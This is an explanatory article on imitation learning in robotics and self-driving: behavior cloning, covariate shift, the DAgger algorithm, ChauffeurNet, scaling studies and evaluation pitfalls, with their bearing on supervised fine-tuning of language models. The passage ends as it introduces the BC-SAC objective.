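# Learning from expert demonstrations in robotics and self-driving, and what carries over to aligning language models

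## How learning from demonstrations works, and why small errors can grow

Learning from demonstrations, or imitation learning, is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill by copying recordings of an expert at work. The expert may be a driver whose car records the steering along with its camera images, an operator who moves a robot arm by remote control, or a person who writes good answers for a language model to copy. Engineers choose this approach when good behavior is easier to show than to specify. For example, millions of people can drive carefully or write a helpful answer, but nobody has written down a satisfactory formula for either.

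Learning from demonstrations dates back to at least the late 1980s, when a neural network called ALVINN learned highway driving by mapping camera images to steering angles. Much the same method now trains robot hands. It is also a standard early step in alignment training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant that behaves as its developers intend. Roboticists have had more than three decades to learn where copying fails, but how much of their experience applies to language models depends on the details of how this kind of learning works.

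### Policies, states and actions

A *state* is the situation a learner faces at one moment, and an *action* is what it does there. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions. Here the policy is a neural network that usually gives a probability for each possible action. The *horizon*, written T, is the number of steps in one run of a task. A *demonstration* is the record of a run in which the expert chose the actions. A robot never observes the full state of the world, only what its sensors pick up. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that the same algorithms work on such partial observations, though the missing information may hurt performance.

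*Behavior cloning* is the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. It cuts the recordings into separate pairs of state and action and treats each pair as an exam question with a known answer: in this state, what did the expert do? Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, so that the policy π gives the expert's actions as high a probability as possible. If the pairs were independent of one another, the probability of the whole data set would be the product of π(a | s) over all of them. A product of many small numbers is awkward to compute with, so practitioners take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and leaves the best θ where it was:

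maximize over θ: Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ), summed over all recorded pairs i.

The negative of this is the cross-entropy loss commonly used to train image classifiers. For a single pair, the loss is about 0.1 if the policy gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, a common substitute is the squared distance between the predicted angle and the expert's. Neither loss includes a term for what happens after the action.

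The same terms apply to both robots and language models. The University of Washington's *Imitation Learning*, a set of lecture slides, applies them to a robot arm that has to place a kettle in a sink. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) applies them to text, where the action is choosing the next *token*, a word or a piece of a word. In its example, the state is "The color of the sky". The model picks "is", the state becomes "The color of the sky is", and the model then picks "blue".

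| | Car | Robot arm | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Camera images and other sensor readings | Camera images and joint positions | The prompt plus the text so far |
| Action | Steering, throttle, brake | Joint torques or velocities | The next token |
| Source of the next state | The car's motion and other traffic | Physics | The old text with the new token appended |
| Demonstration | A recorded human drive | A run under remote control | A written answer |
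| Horizon | Control steps in a drive | Control steps in one attempt | Tokens in an answer |

The plainest difference is in the row on the next state. Appending a token has only one possible result, which the model's developers know in advance, whereas a car may skid or a kettle may slip. But when a language model runs programs or browses web pages, what they return also becomes part of the state, which makes the model's situation more like the robot's.

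### Supervised fine-tuning is behavior cloning

For a language model, behavior cloning is called *supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the objective as the sum of log p(y | x) over pairs of a prompt x and an answer y. This is the formula above in different notation, since the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. During training, the model always predicts the next token from the expert's preceding words, never from words it wrote itself. Training may also weight every token equally. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) observes that, for models that operate websites, this gives the click the agent carries out no more weight than filler in its written reasoning.

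Before SFT, developers pretrain a model to predict the next token of an enormous body of text. Sun and van der Schaar also class this as behavior cloning, with the people who wrote the text as the demonstrators. Developers then run SFT on a much smaller set of example answers. They usually follow it with reinforcement learning, often from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers instead of writing them. Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers now often have a stronger model produce the examples, or have the model being trained generate its own, according to *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks.

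*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two effects that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can have. It can enable behavior that the model almost never produced before, or it can change how likely the model's existing behaviors are, as when it adjusts style. Training a robot policy from a blank network has only the first effect.

### Covariate shift

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the inputs a system sees in use come from the same source as its training data. This is reasonable for a spam filter, since how it labels one message doesn't affect the next. The assumption fails for a policy, because it trains on states the expert reached, but in use its own actions determine which states come next. This difference between the states seen in training and in use is called *covariate shift*. When each mistake makes later mistakes more likely, the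 result is called *compounding error*.

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, trained a small quadrotor to fly through forest with a single cheap camera by copying human pilots. Good pilots avoid trees early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller was less precise and sometimes flew straight towards a trunk, closer than any pilot had been. Only a hard turn would help there, and the recordings contained none because the pilots had been skilled enough not to need them.

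Covariate shift can also arise from the learner's own past actions. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. A driver who braked a moment ago is almost always still braking now, so the network learns to predict the current action from the previous one instead of from the light or the pedestrians. This works very well on recorded drives, but when the network drives the car, one mistaken touch of the brake becomes its next input, which leads it to brake again, and the car stays stopped.

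This explains why a policy can do well on recordings and badly in use. *Open-loop evaluation* compares a policy's predictions with recorded logs, so the next state is always the one the expert reached, however wrong the prediction was. In *closed-loop evaluation*, the policy acts, and its actions affect the states it meets next. Engineers also use "open loop" and "closed loop" to describe control. Stanford's *Imitation Learning*, another set of lecture slides, contrasts a closed-loop robot policy that makes a new decision every 20 milliseconds with one that predicts a short sequence of actions, an *action chunk*, and carries it out open loop, without new observations until the sequence ends.

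This shift can be measured in language models. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) studied two models trained by SFT to fix software, using runs of a stronger expert model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experiment converted the history of each run, turn by turn, into vectors and computed the statistical distance between the trained models' histories and the expert's. The distance grew as the runs went on, even though the models had trained on this same expert. This shows that text-based learners leave the expert's distribution, but not necessarily that they fail more, since two competent programmers may also diverge as they work on the same repair.

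### The quadratic bound

How much can the shift cost? Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classical answer. Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of a run. Let e be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the *expert* visits. This is the error that a test on held-out recordings estimates. Then

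J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²e.

As long as the learner has agreed with the expert at every step, it is in the state the expert would have reached and has incurred the same cost. After the first disagreement, its cost can exceed the expert's by at most 1 per step. The chance that it has disagreed by a given step is at most the sum of the error probabilities up to that step, which is at most Te. So each of the T steps adds an expected extra cost of at most Te, for a total of at most T²e. If the errors are spread evenly over the run, the chance of a disagreement by step t is at most te, and the total is at most e(1 + 2 + … + T). This is about half of T²e, but it still grows with the square of the horizon.

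Suppose a learner leaves the expert's path with probability e = 0.001 at each step and, in the worst case, never returns, so every step from then on is wrong. The chance that step t is wrong is then 1 − (1 − e)^t, and summing this over all T steps of the run gives the expected number of wrong steps. If the learner instead recovers immediately after each slip, only the slips count, and the expected number is eT.

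| Horizon | Wrong steps if it recovers at once | Wrong steps if it never returns | Upper bound, T²e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | about 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 368 | 1,000 |

Both learners would get 99.9% of actions right on recorded data. Individual runs differ widely from the averages. At 100 steps, about nine runs in ten are flawless, and the rest go wrong for about half their length. At 1,000 steps, 63% of runs have left the path. The average number of wrong steps grows about 75-fold, from 4.9 to 368, rather than 100-fold, because a run cannot contain more wrong steps than steps. Between the extremes, the number of wrong steps depends on how long the learner takes to return to the path. A learner that needs ten steps on average makes about 10 wrong steps in 1,000.

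An example in lecture slides from Harvard nearly reaches the bound. The expert makes one choice at the start, which leads to a good state, and stays there for the rest of the run. The wrong choice leads to a state that the expert never visits and where the learner earns nothing. Suppose the learner errs only at that first choice. If its error averages e over a run of T steps, it chooses wrongly with probability eT, and its expected loss is eT(T − 1). With e = 0.001 and 100 steps, that is 9.9, just under the bound of 10. The loss depends on which steps the errors fall on, and an average error rate doesn't show that.

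A second example is closer to generating text. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites a result by Kääriäinen on predicting a sequence one output at a time. The learner predicts each output from the correct previous output during training, but from its own previous output in use. One wrong output then makes the following ones wrong until a second error cancels the first. The expected number of mistakes in T outputs is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1))/(4e) + 1/2, where e is the error rate in training. For e = 0.001, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 outputs and 284 in 1,000.

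Small errors can grow this way but don't always, and Spencer and colleagues distinguish three cases. In the easy case, the learner's network can represent the expert's policy (*realizability*), so enough data drives e toward zero and plain behavior cloning succeeds. They found that the standard simulated benchmarks of the time were all easy cases, and that naive behavior cloning did excellently on them. In the hard case, the learner is *misspecified*, meaning it cannot represent the expert's policy, and the expert never enters some of the states the learner falls into. The performance gap between learner and expert then unavoidably grows with the square of the horizon, unless the expert provides further help. In the intermediate case, the learner is misspecified but the expert visits every relevant state at least occasionally, so the recordings contain some examples of recovery. If the learner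 reaches no state more than C times as often as the expert does, the gap grows with C and only linearly with the horizon. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real tasks belong here. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that the gap need not grow quadratically in a broad class of realizable cases.

### DAgger

The training data doesn't include the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to, so the obvious remedy is to add those states, labeled with the correct actions. In 2011, Ross and colleagues published an algorithm that does this, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation).

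1. The expert performs the task, and behavior cloning on the recordings gives a first policy.
2. The current policy performs the task itself, mistakes included, while the system records every state it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The new pairs of state and action join all the earlier ones in a single growing data set.
5. Behavior cloning on the whole set gives the next policy, and the process returns to step 2.

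After a set number of rounds, the experimenter keeps the policy that does best in validation. In one variant, the expert takes some of the actions in the early rounds, when a poor policy would otherwise spend time in states that a better one will never reach.

*On-policy data* consists of states that the learner itself reached, along with any feedback attached to them, while off-policy data consists of recordings of someone else's behavior. Zhao and colleagues use this distinction to organize all of language-model training. They class SFT on written answers as off-policy and reinforcement learning on a model's own newly sampled answers as on-policy.

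The 2011 experiments included two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a simple linear controller learned to copy a human's steering on a track that floats in space. Behavior cloning did not improve with more data, because each new lap by the expert was much like the last and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap of about 1,000 labeled images, the controller no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings contained no examples of what to do when pressed against one. DAgger collected expert labels for the positions where its policies got stuck, so they learned to get free.

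The third experiment, on handwriting, showed a much smaller benefit. The task was to read words one letter at a time, using the previous predicted letter as a hint for the next. A classifier without the hint got 82% of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter as the hint raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. Ross and colleagues point out that only a small part of the input, the previous letter, depended on the learner's own output. The image of the next letter stayed the same whatever mistake came before it. By contrast, most of a language model's input partway through a long answer may be its own output.

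### When the cost becomes linear

On-policy labels alone do not guarantee a low total cost, because even an expert cannot recover from some mistakes. *Recoverability* is how well the expert can limit the harm from one wrong action by taking over immediately afterwards. Let u be the largest increase in total cost that one wrong action can cause, across all states and actions, if the expert finishes the run. A small u means high recoverability. Foster and colleagues define the same quantity in terms of lost reward. If a car drifts half a meter within its lane, the extra cost is small because a good driver can straighten it out in a second or two. If the car goes over a cliff, the extra cost grows with the length of the journey remaining.

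Ross and colleagues proved that if a policy disagrees with the expert with probability e on the states that *it* visits, then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTe.

The proof starts with a run in which the expert takes every step. It then has the learner take the first step and the expert the rest, then the learner take the first two, and so on until the learner takes all T steps. Each change replaces one expert action with the learner's. The learner's action differs from the expert's with probability e on average, and when it does, it makes the run worse by at most u, because the expert takes over afterward. Together, the T changes make the run worse by at most uTe on average.

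For the cost to grow only linearly with the horizon, the learner must therefore have a low error rate on its own states, and u must stay roughly constant as tasks get longer. DAgger works toward the first condition, but behavior cloning does not. The learner in the worked example that never returns to the path may well be in a recoverable world, where an expert could return in one step. It stays off the path because it was never taught how to return, which DAgger would teach it. In the fork example, no later action helps, so u is nearly T and the bound is quadratic again. Mistakes in Super Tux Kart are easier to recover from because the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track.

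DAgger's guarantee also depends on how well a single policy can fit all the data. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one policy in the series has an extra cost of about uTe, where e is now the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. If the network is too weak to fit both the original demonstrations and the expert's corrections, e stays high however many labels the expert supplies.

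### What DAgger demands of the expert

The method needs an expert who is available throughout training and can name the right action in states the expert would never have reached. This was easy for Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a program that had full access to the game's internal state and could label 5,000 data points each round.

Human pilots found it harder to provide the labels. On the forest drone, Ross and colleagues had the pilot indicate the right command with a joystick while the learned policy did the flying. Because the drone did not respond to the joystick, pilots could not feel how strongly they were turning and tended to exaggerate, and the policy could then learn the exaggeration. A line on the video image that showed where the current command would lead improved their labels. Pilots also reacted late to unexpected turns, so the researchers let them label recordings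 played back at a third of the real speed. DAgger in its pure form requires the learner to follow its policy even into collisions, so the researchers allowed the pilots to take over or force a landing. This left the most dangerous states out of the data, but DAgger's guarantee still holds as long as some learnable policy can stay within the safe region. In indoor tests the pilot no longer had to intervene after three rounds, and outdoors the drone avoided more than 680 trees over more than 3 kilometers.

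Human-gated DAgger, a widely used variant, requires less from the expert, who watches the policy and takes full control when it makes a mistake. The system then adds the correction to the data. Stanford's *Imitation Learning* rates this as a much more practical way to collect corrections, but notes that in some settings people cannot catch mistakes fast enough. If the original form of DAgger were applied to a language model, a human expert would have the strange task of reading the model's half-written and perhaps already flawed answer and supplying the right next token at every position.

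### Does the argument transfer?

A language model takes its own earlier words as input, so the classical argument applies to it at least in theory, and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* applies the quadratic bound to web agents unchanged. There are three main views on whether the bound describes what happens to models fine-tuned on human-written answers. The first is that these models, like robots, drift into situations their demonstrations never covered. The second is that text generation largely avoids this problem. The third is that a mismatch between what the demonstrator and the learner know or can do is what carries over from robotics.

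## Self-driving: what copying human drivers achieved and where it failed

Driving was one of the earliest real-world tests of behavior cloning, and covariate shift showed up right away, two decades before Ross and Bagnell proved their bound. Networks learned to follow a lane from a few minutes of human driving, but traffic was much harder. Engineers stopped relying on plain copying because of the ways cloned drivers failed in traffic.

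### Staying in the lane

ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version, which Dean Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* (1989), trained on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes instead of human driving. Each scene was paired with the turn that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead. After training, the network steered the van along a 400-meter path through woods on the campus at half a meter per second. Pomerleau hoped to train on real human driving next, and foresaw that the network would also need examples of how to return to the center after a mistake.

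By 1991 Pomerleau had a solution, described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The software shifted every camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimeters, to imitate the view from a van up to 1.75 meters out of place. It then adjusted the driver's steering to correct for each displacement. Each frame of good driving became 15 training examples, the original and 14 simulated recoveries.

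Long straight stretches could also make the network forget how to take a curve, because the images were nearly identical. To prevent this, ALVINN trained on a rolling set of 200 images. Each new batch of 15 replaced the ten images on which the network had the smallest error and five picked at random. The random replacements kept the driver's occasional steering mistakes from piling up in the set. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer along parts of the road it had never seen, at up to the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a highway. They drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or they came to a difficult intersection.

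A short training drive also misses rare events. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, noted that a four-minute training run includes few passing cars, if any, and that the network could steer erratically when one appeared later. He modeled how such events look and added the results to the training data. A network trained on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour.

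A quarter of a century after ALVINN, NVIDIA tried the same idea with a much larger network. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that mapped the raw pixels of one front-facing camera to steering commands, with no separate step for finding lane markings or planning a path. The network, later named PilotNet, had nine layers, according to *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017). Its output was 1/r, where r is the turning radius, so driving straight corresponds to zero instead of infinity. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes extra cameras mounted to the left and right, which recorded roughly what the center camera would have seen if the car had been out of position. The team paired those images with steering that led back to the middle of the lane.

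Both projects got their recovery examples without asking the driver for more labels, because anyone who knows how far a car is from the center of its lane can use geometry to calculate how to steer it back. There is no comparable formula for correcting a language model's half-written answer once it has gone wrong.

On an empty road, cloning may now need less synthetic recovery data. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small network on about 3.3 hours of recordings from the autopilot of CARLA, a driving simulator. The network drove for hours without a collision, although Kieto added no synthetic examples of recovering from errors. The evidence is weak because Kieto watched these drives but did not score them systematically. The recordings also began with the car slightly off-center, so they contained some small corrections.

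### Intersections and traffic

When ALVINN came to a fork, its network could output two conflicting directions at once, and the van's steering would swing between them. More recordings of the same kind don't fix this, because drivers at the same junction turn left, turn right or go straight, and the image doesn't show which a driver intends. A network that minimizes squared error does best by predicting the average of their directions, which may match none of the roads.

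Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, gave the network a navigation command as an extra input, such as an instruction to turn right at the next intersection. This worked in a simulated town and on a one-fifth-scale robotic truck. Without the command, the network had no information about the route the demonstrator was following. This was a simple case of the mismatch on which the third view of language models is based, and the missing knowledge fitted into a short command.

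Other road users were a bigger obstacle. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) introduced a CARLA benchmark called NoCrash. It ends a trip as a failure at the first substantial collision, whereas an older CARLA benchmark counted a trip as successful if the car reached its goal, even after a collision. The car drives each of 25 routes with no traffic, regular traffic and dense traffic. The demonstrator was a program with full access to the simulator's state, so poor demonstrations could not explain the network's bad driving. The 2019 network was deeper than the 2017 one and also learned to predict the car's own speed. By default it trained on ten hours of demonstrations.

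| Success rate on NoCrash | 2017 network, training conditions | 2017 network, new town and weather | 2019 network, training conditions | 2019 network, new town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty town | 79% | 24% | 97% | 90% |
| Regular traffic | 60% | 13% | 83% | 56% |
| Dense traffic | 21% | 2% | 42% | 24% |

When the streets were empty, the better network did almost as well in unfamiliar surroundings as in familiar ones. In dense traffic it still failed more than half its trips, even in the town where it was trained.

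More demonstrations did not help much. Codevilla and colleagues trained the 2019 network on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours, and ten hours gave the best results in most settings, including dense traffic. They blame a lack of variety, because all the recordings came from one small simulated town and each extra hour mostly added more of the same. The network also reacted better to common car models and colors than to unusual ones. From twelve training runs that differed only in their random seed, Codevilla and colleagues estimated that the seed could change the success rate in dense traffic by up to 42%. In one pair of runs, one network braked too little and ran into other cars, while the other kept stopping for no reason and ran out of time.

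### Causal confusion and the inertia problem

Much of the harm from extra data came from cloned cars that stopped, for example at a red light, and never moved again. Codevilla and colleagues named this the *inertia problem*. They attributed a failed trip to it if the car had stood still with no throttle applied for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data.

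The cause lies in the recordings. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while the car logs ten frames per second. In about 300 frames the driver keeps the car stationary, and in perhaps one the driver pulls away from a standstill. A network that learns "if speed is zero, stay put" predicts all but one of these actions correctly without using the light. When it drives, it never pulls away after stopping, because staying put keeps the speed at zero.

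This is an example of *causal confusion*, which de Haan and colleagues analyzed in 2019. A learner that only watches can't distinguish what caused the expert's action from what accompanied it. The driver stayed still because the light was red, and the low speed was a consequence. On recorded drives, the red light and the low speed both predict the next action well, but speed is far easier to read than a traffic light is to detect in a camera image. The car in Spencer and colleagues' example, which brakes because it has just braked, makes the same mistake with a different input.

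The network needs the speed input to judge when to accelerate or brake, so removing it is not a good solution. The 2019 network kept the speed input but also had to predict its speed from the image, which led it to learn visual cues such as open road and traffic lights. In the new town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck.

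### ChauffeurNet

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, found that pure imitation wasn't enough, even with a lot of data and a simplified task. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 30 million examples, or 60 days of continuous driving by human experts. A separate perception system turned the sensor data into a simple map seen from above, with boxes for other road users and markings for lanes, traffic lights and the intended route. The network only had to plan the car's path for the next two seconds, and a conventional controller worked out the steering and acceleration. The cloned driver could stop at signs and follow lanes, but it would get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it.

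The remedies dealt with different failures. The first, which Bansal and colleagues called past-motion dropout, addressed causal confusion. The network's input included a trail of the car's recent positions, so it could learn to stop at a stop sign only when the trail showed that the car was already slowing down. A car that learned this would never begin to slow when it drove itself. For half of the training examples, they deleted all of the trail except the current position, so the network had to find the reason for stopping in the scene itself.

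To teach the network to recover, they altered the recorded drives. They took a stretch of the expert's path, moved its midpoint by up to half a meter in each direction, turned the car's heading there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the new point and the original start and end. The second half of the curve showed the car returning to its path. They threw out curves too sharp to drive but kept those that left the road or ran into another vehicle. In training, they gave each altered example one tenth the weight of a real one so that the network would not learn to swerve.

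Some of these altered paths led through parked cars, and copying them would be a mistake. Bansal and colleagues therefore added two penalties that did not depend on the expert's path. One grew with the overlap between the car's predicted position and other road users, and the other with its overlap with anything off the road. A third penalty grew when the car strayed from the shape of the path in the training example, regardless of the car's speed. The collision penalty would have had little effect without the artificial crashes, because the experts never crashed, and once the network had learned to predict positions close to theirs, the penalty was nearly always zero. Finally, they used *imitation dropout*. On a random half of the examples, they switched off the terms that rewarded matching the example's positions, headings and speeds, leaving only the penalties and other signals from the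 scene.

They tested the ingredients one at a time in closed-loop simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. All five versions used past-motion dropout.

| Training | Passing a parked car | Recovering after starting off course |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Collided about half the time, sometimes got stuck | Never recovered |
| Plus altered paths | Collided about half the time | Recovered in the slower half of cases |
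| Plus penalties | Collided about half the time | Recovered in the slower half of cases |
| Same, with imitation at half weight | Collided about half the time | Always recovered |
| Same, with imitation dropout instead | Collided in 10% of cases | Always recovered |

Altered paths taught the network to correct its drift, as ALVINN's shifted images had done, but not to drive around a parked car. Adding the penalties did not teach it this either, as long as imitation applied to every example. It seems the network had to train without exact copying some of the time before it could learn to avoid collisions. In the remaining 10% of cases, the car approached so fast that perhaps no driver could have avoided the crash.

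Behind a slow-moving car, the full version, which used imitation dropout, did worse than the version with imitation at half weight, because it sometimes tried to overtake too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road. But the full version did seem to respond to the right causes, since its behavior changed as it should in every test where the researchers removed stop signs or other vehicles from the simulated scene. It also drove a real car, handling turns and stop signs. Bansal and colleagues still rated it below conventional motion planning, and expected that rare or highly interactive situations would require practice in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning.

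This approach avoided the main burden of DAgger because no expert had to label the learner's mistakes. But the engineers had to know in advance which mistakes mattered and how to write them as penalties, which is easier for mistakes that are simple to measure, such as overlap with a parked car.

### Does more data fix it?

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. That is about 300 times as much as the sixty days of driving ChauffeurNet had. Of the networks discussed here, this one is the most like a language model. It represents the movements of cars, cyclists and pedestrians as tokens from a fixed vocabulary and learns to predict the next token from the recorded ones before it, much as SFT does with words. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that such coarse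 tokens may limit compounding error by keeping small inaccuracies out of the model's input.

They trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, and found that prediction error fell smoothly as computing power grew. With ten times the compute, the best model was about 4.3 times larger and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. At equal compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so driving needed more data relative to model size. They tentatively suggest that a model needs many more recordings because less common kinds of driving are spread so thinly through them.

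The more important result is that the number of failed scenarios in closed-loop driving fell steadily as training compute grew. After brief additional training to follow a route, each model drove simulated 30-second scenarios. Ten times a second, it sampled 128 possible plans, chose one close to the consensus with some preference for making progress, and carried out the first tenth of a second of that plan. A scenario counted as failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The trend therefore shows that larger models drive more like people, but it does not by itself show how much less often they crash.

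*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result for policies trained on up to 4 million demonstrations, about 30,000 hours, with raw camera and laser data as input. Open-loop error fell as a power law in the amount of data, with exponent −0.188. In closed-loop simulation, scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising, but gains in safety and comfort slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar flattening in a smaller experiment, where the closed-loop results of behavior cloning approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. Randomly removing other vehicles from the simulation should have made driving easier, but the cloned policy drove worse. It had evidently learned to rely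 on cars that should not have mattered, so the extra data had not eliminated causal confusion.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Waymo enlarged the model along with the data, while Zheng and colleagues studied the effect of data alone, and tested closed-loop driving in only 100 scenarios that did not fully match their open-loop tests. A curve that levels off above zero also fits Waymo's prediction error better than one that keeps falling, and Jeon and colleagues regard their own plateau as the same pattern. Even where no plateau is visible, an exponent of −0.188 means that halving the error takes about 40 times as much data.

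The kind of data engineers add matters a great deal. Zheng and colleagues raised the number of examples of one rare kind of lane change from about 5,000 to 22,000 while keeping the total constant, and the error in that situation fell by 33%. On their overall curve, a drop of that size would take about eight times the entire data set. In *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) also argue that developers should choose recordings for their value instead of accumulating routine miles. More data does improve cloned drivers, but these studies give little reason to expect that volume alone will remove the remaining failures.

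### Why good predictions can go with bad driving

Several of these disagreements depend on how researchers measure performance. On 10,000 recorded examples, plain cloning predicted the expert's path more accurately than the full ChauffeurNet, even though the full ChauffeurNet was by far the better driver. Those examples covered only situations that a good driver gets into. When Bansal and colleagues tested on altered paths that started off course, plain cloning made larger errors than the version trained on such paths.

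Open-loop tests have other flaws. A network loses points if it would have waited safely behind a cyclist whom the recorded driver overtook. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that other road users typically don't react in these tests, and *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the tests cannot measure whether a policy recovers from its errors. They also reward the shortcut behind the inertia problem. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, recount that a simple network once reached state-of-the-art open-loop scores on nuScenes, a standard set of recorded drives, using only the car's own speed and acceleration and no information about the road.

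Wang and colleagues compared published scores for seven driving systems and found no significant correlation between distance error on recorded drives and closed-loop performance. The system with the smallest error, UniAD, had the second-worst closed-loop score. A newer open-loop test called NAVSIM checks whether the predicted path hits something, leaves the road or makes too little progress. Its ranking of eight systems largely agreed with the closed-loop ranking (a correlation of 0.90). The clearest exception was an extremely cautious system that came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving, where it lost points for being too slow.

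However, Waymo found that open-loop and closed-loop results improved together within a single family of models. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons mixed systems with different designs, sizes and training objectives, any of which could break the correlation between the two results. An open-loop score may be a fair guide to whether a larger version of the same model drives better, but a poor way to compare two different models.

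Closed-loop tests can also mislead. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined Bench2Drive, the CARLA benchmark that supplied the closed-loop scores in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Bench2Drive's comfort score divided each drive into one-second pieces and counted the smooth ones, so a car that had stopped permanently kept earning points. Across eight models, comfort scores had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent stationary.

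The benchmark's default controller also often replaced a model's steering with steering toward the next point on the route, which hid the drift that closed-loop tests are meant to reveal. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues turned this off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53 to 20 and it completed no route successfully, while the score of VAD, another well-known model, did not change. With the default controller on, a program that ignored all its sensors and drove toward the route points at a constant speed scored 49, within five points of both models.

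## Rare situations on the road

Suppose a hazard such as a truck shedding its load occurs once in a million miles. The 5.6 million miles of human driving in Waymo's scaling study would include it about six times. If each occurrence lasts ten seconds, they total one minute in 447,000 hours. Behavior cloning minimizes the average loss over all recorded moments, so a policy that handles all six badly has almost the same training loss as one that handles them well.

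The *long tail* consists of the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together matter for safety. If 1,000 kinds of hazard each occurred once in 10 million miles, independently of one another, a car would meet one of them about every 10,000 miles. Yet 5.6 million miles of logs would probably contain no example of about 570 of the kinds. Ten times as much driving would include nearly all 1,000, but only about six times each, and even rarer kinds would remain a concern.

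Recoveries from the driver's own serious mistakes are also scarce, as they were in the forest drone pilots' recordings. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites a US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometers. At that rate, Waymo's logs would contain about 11 crashes, and the driving in the seconds before a crash is often a bad example to imitate.

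Developers can search their driving logs for rare cases. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *nuReasoning* with recordings from the self-driving company Motional. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, rated the difficulty of 30-second clips from 1 to 10, and people checked every clip that scored 5 or more. A clip qualified only if something unusual had changed how the car drove, so a strange vehicle parked out of the way did not count. The reviewers confirmed about 82% of the clips they checked, and the final dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each. A search like this gives rare cases more weight in training, but it can't find hazards that the fleet has never encountered.

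### Adding a reward to imitation

Reinforcement learning (RL) can teach a policy to avoid a danger without a demonstration of the right response. It needs a simulator in which the danger can arise and a reward that penalizes the bad outcome. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined this with imitation at Waymo. Their method, BC-SAC, adds behavior cloning to soft actor-critic, a standard RL algorithm that trains a policy together with a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow an action. The combined objective is

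maximize over π: E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[log π(a | s)].

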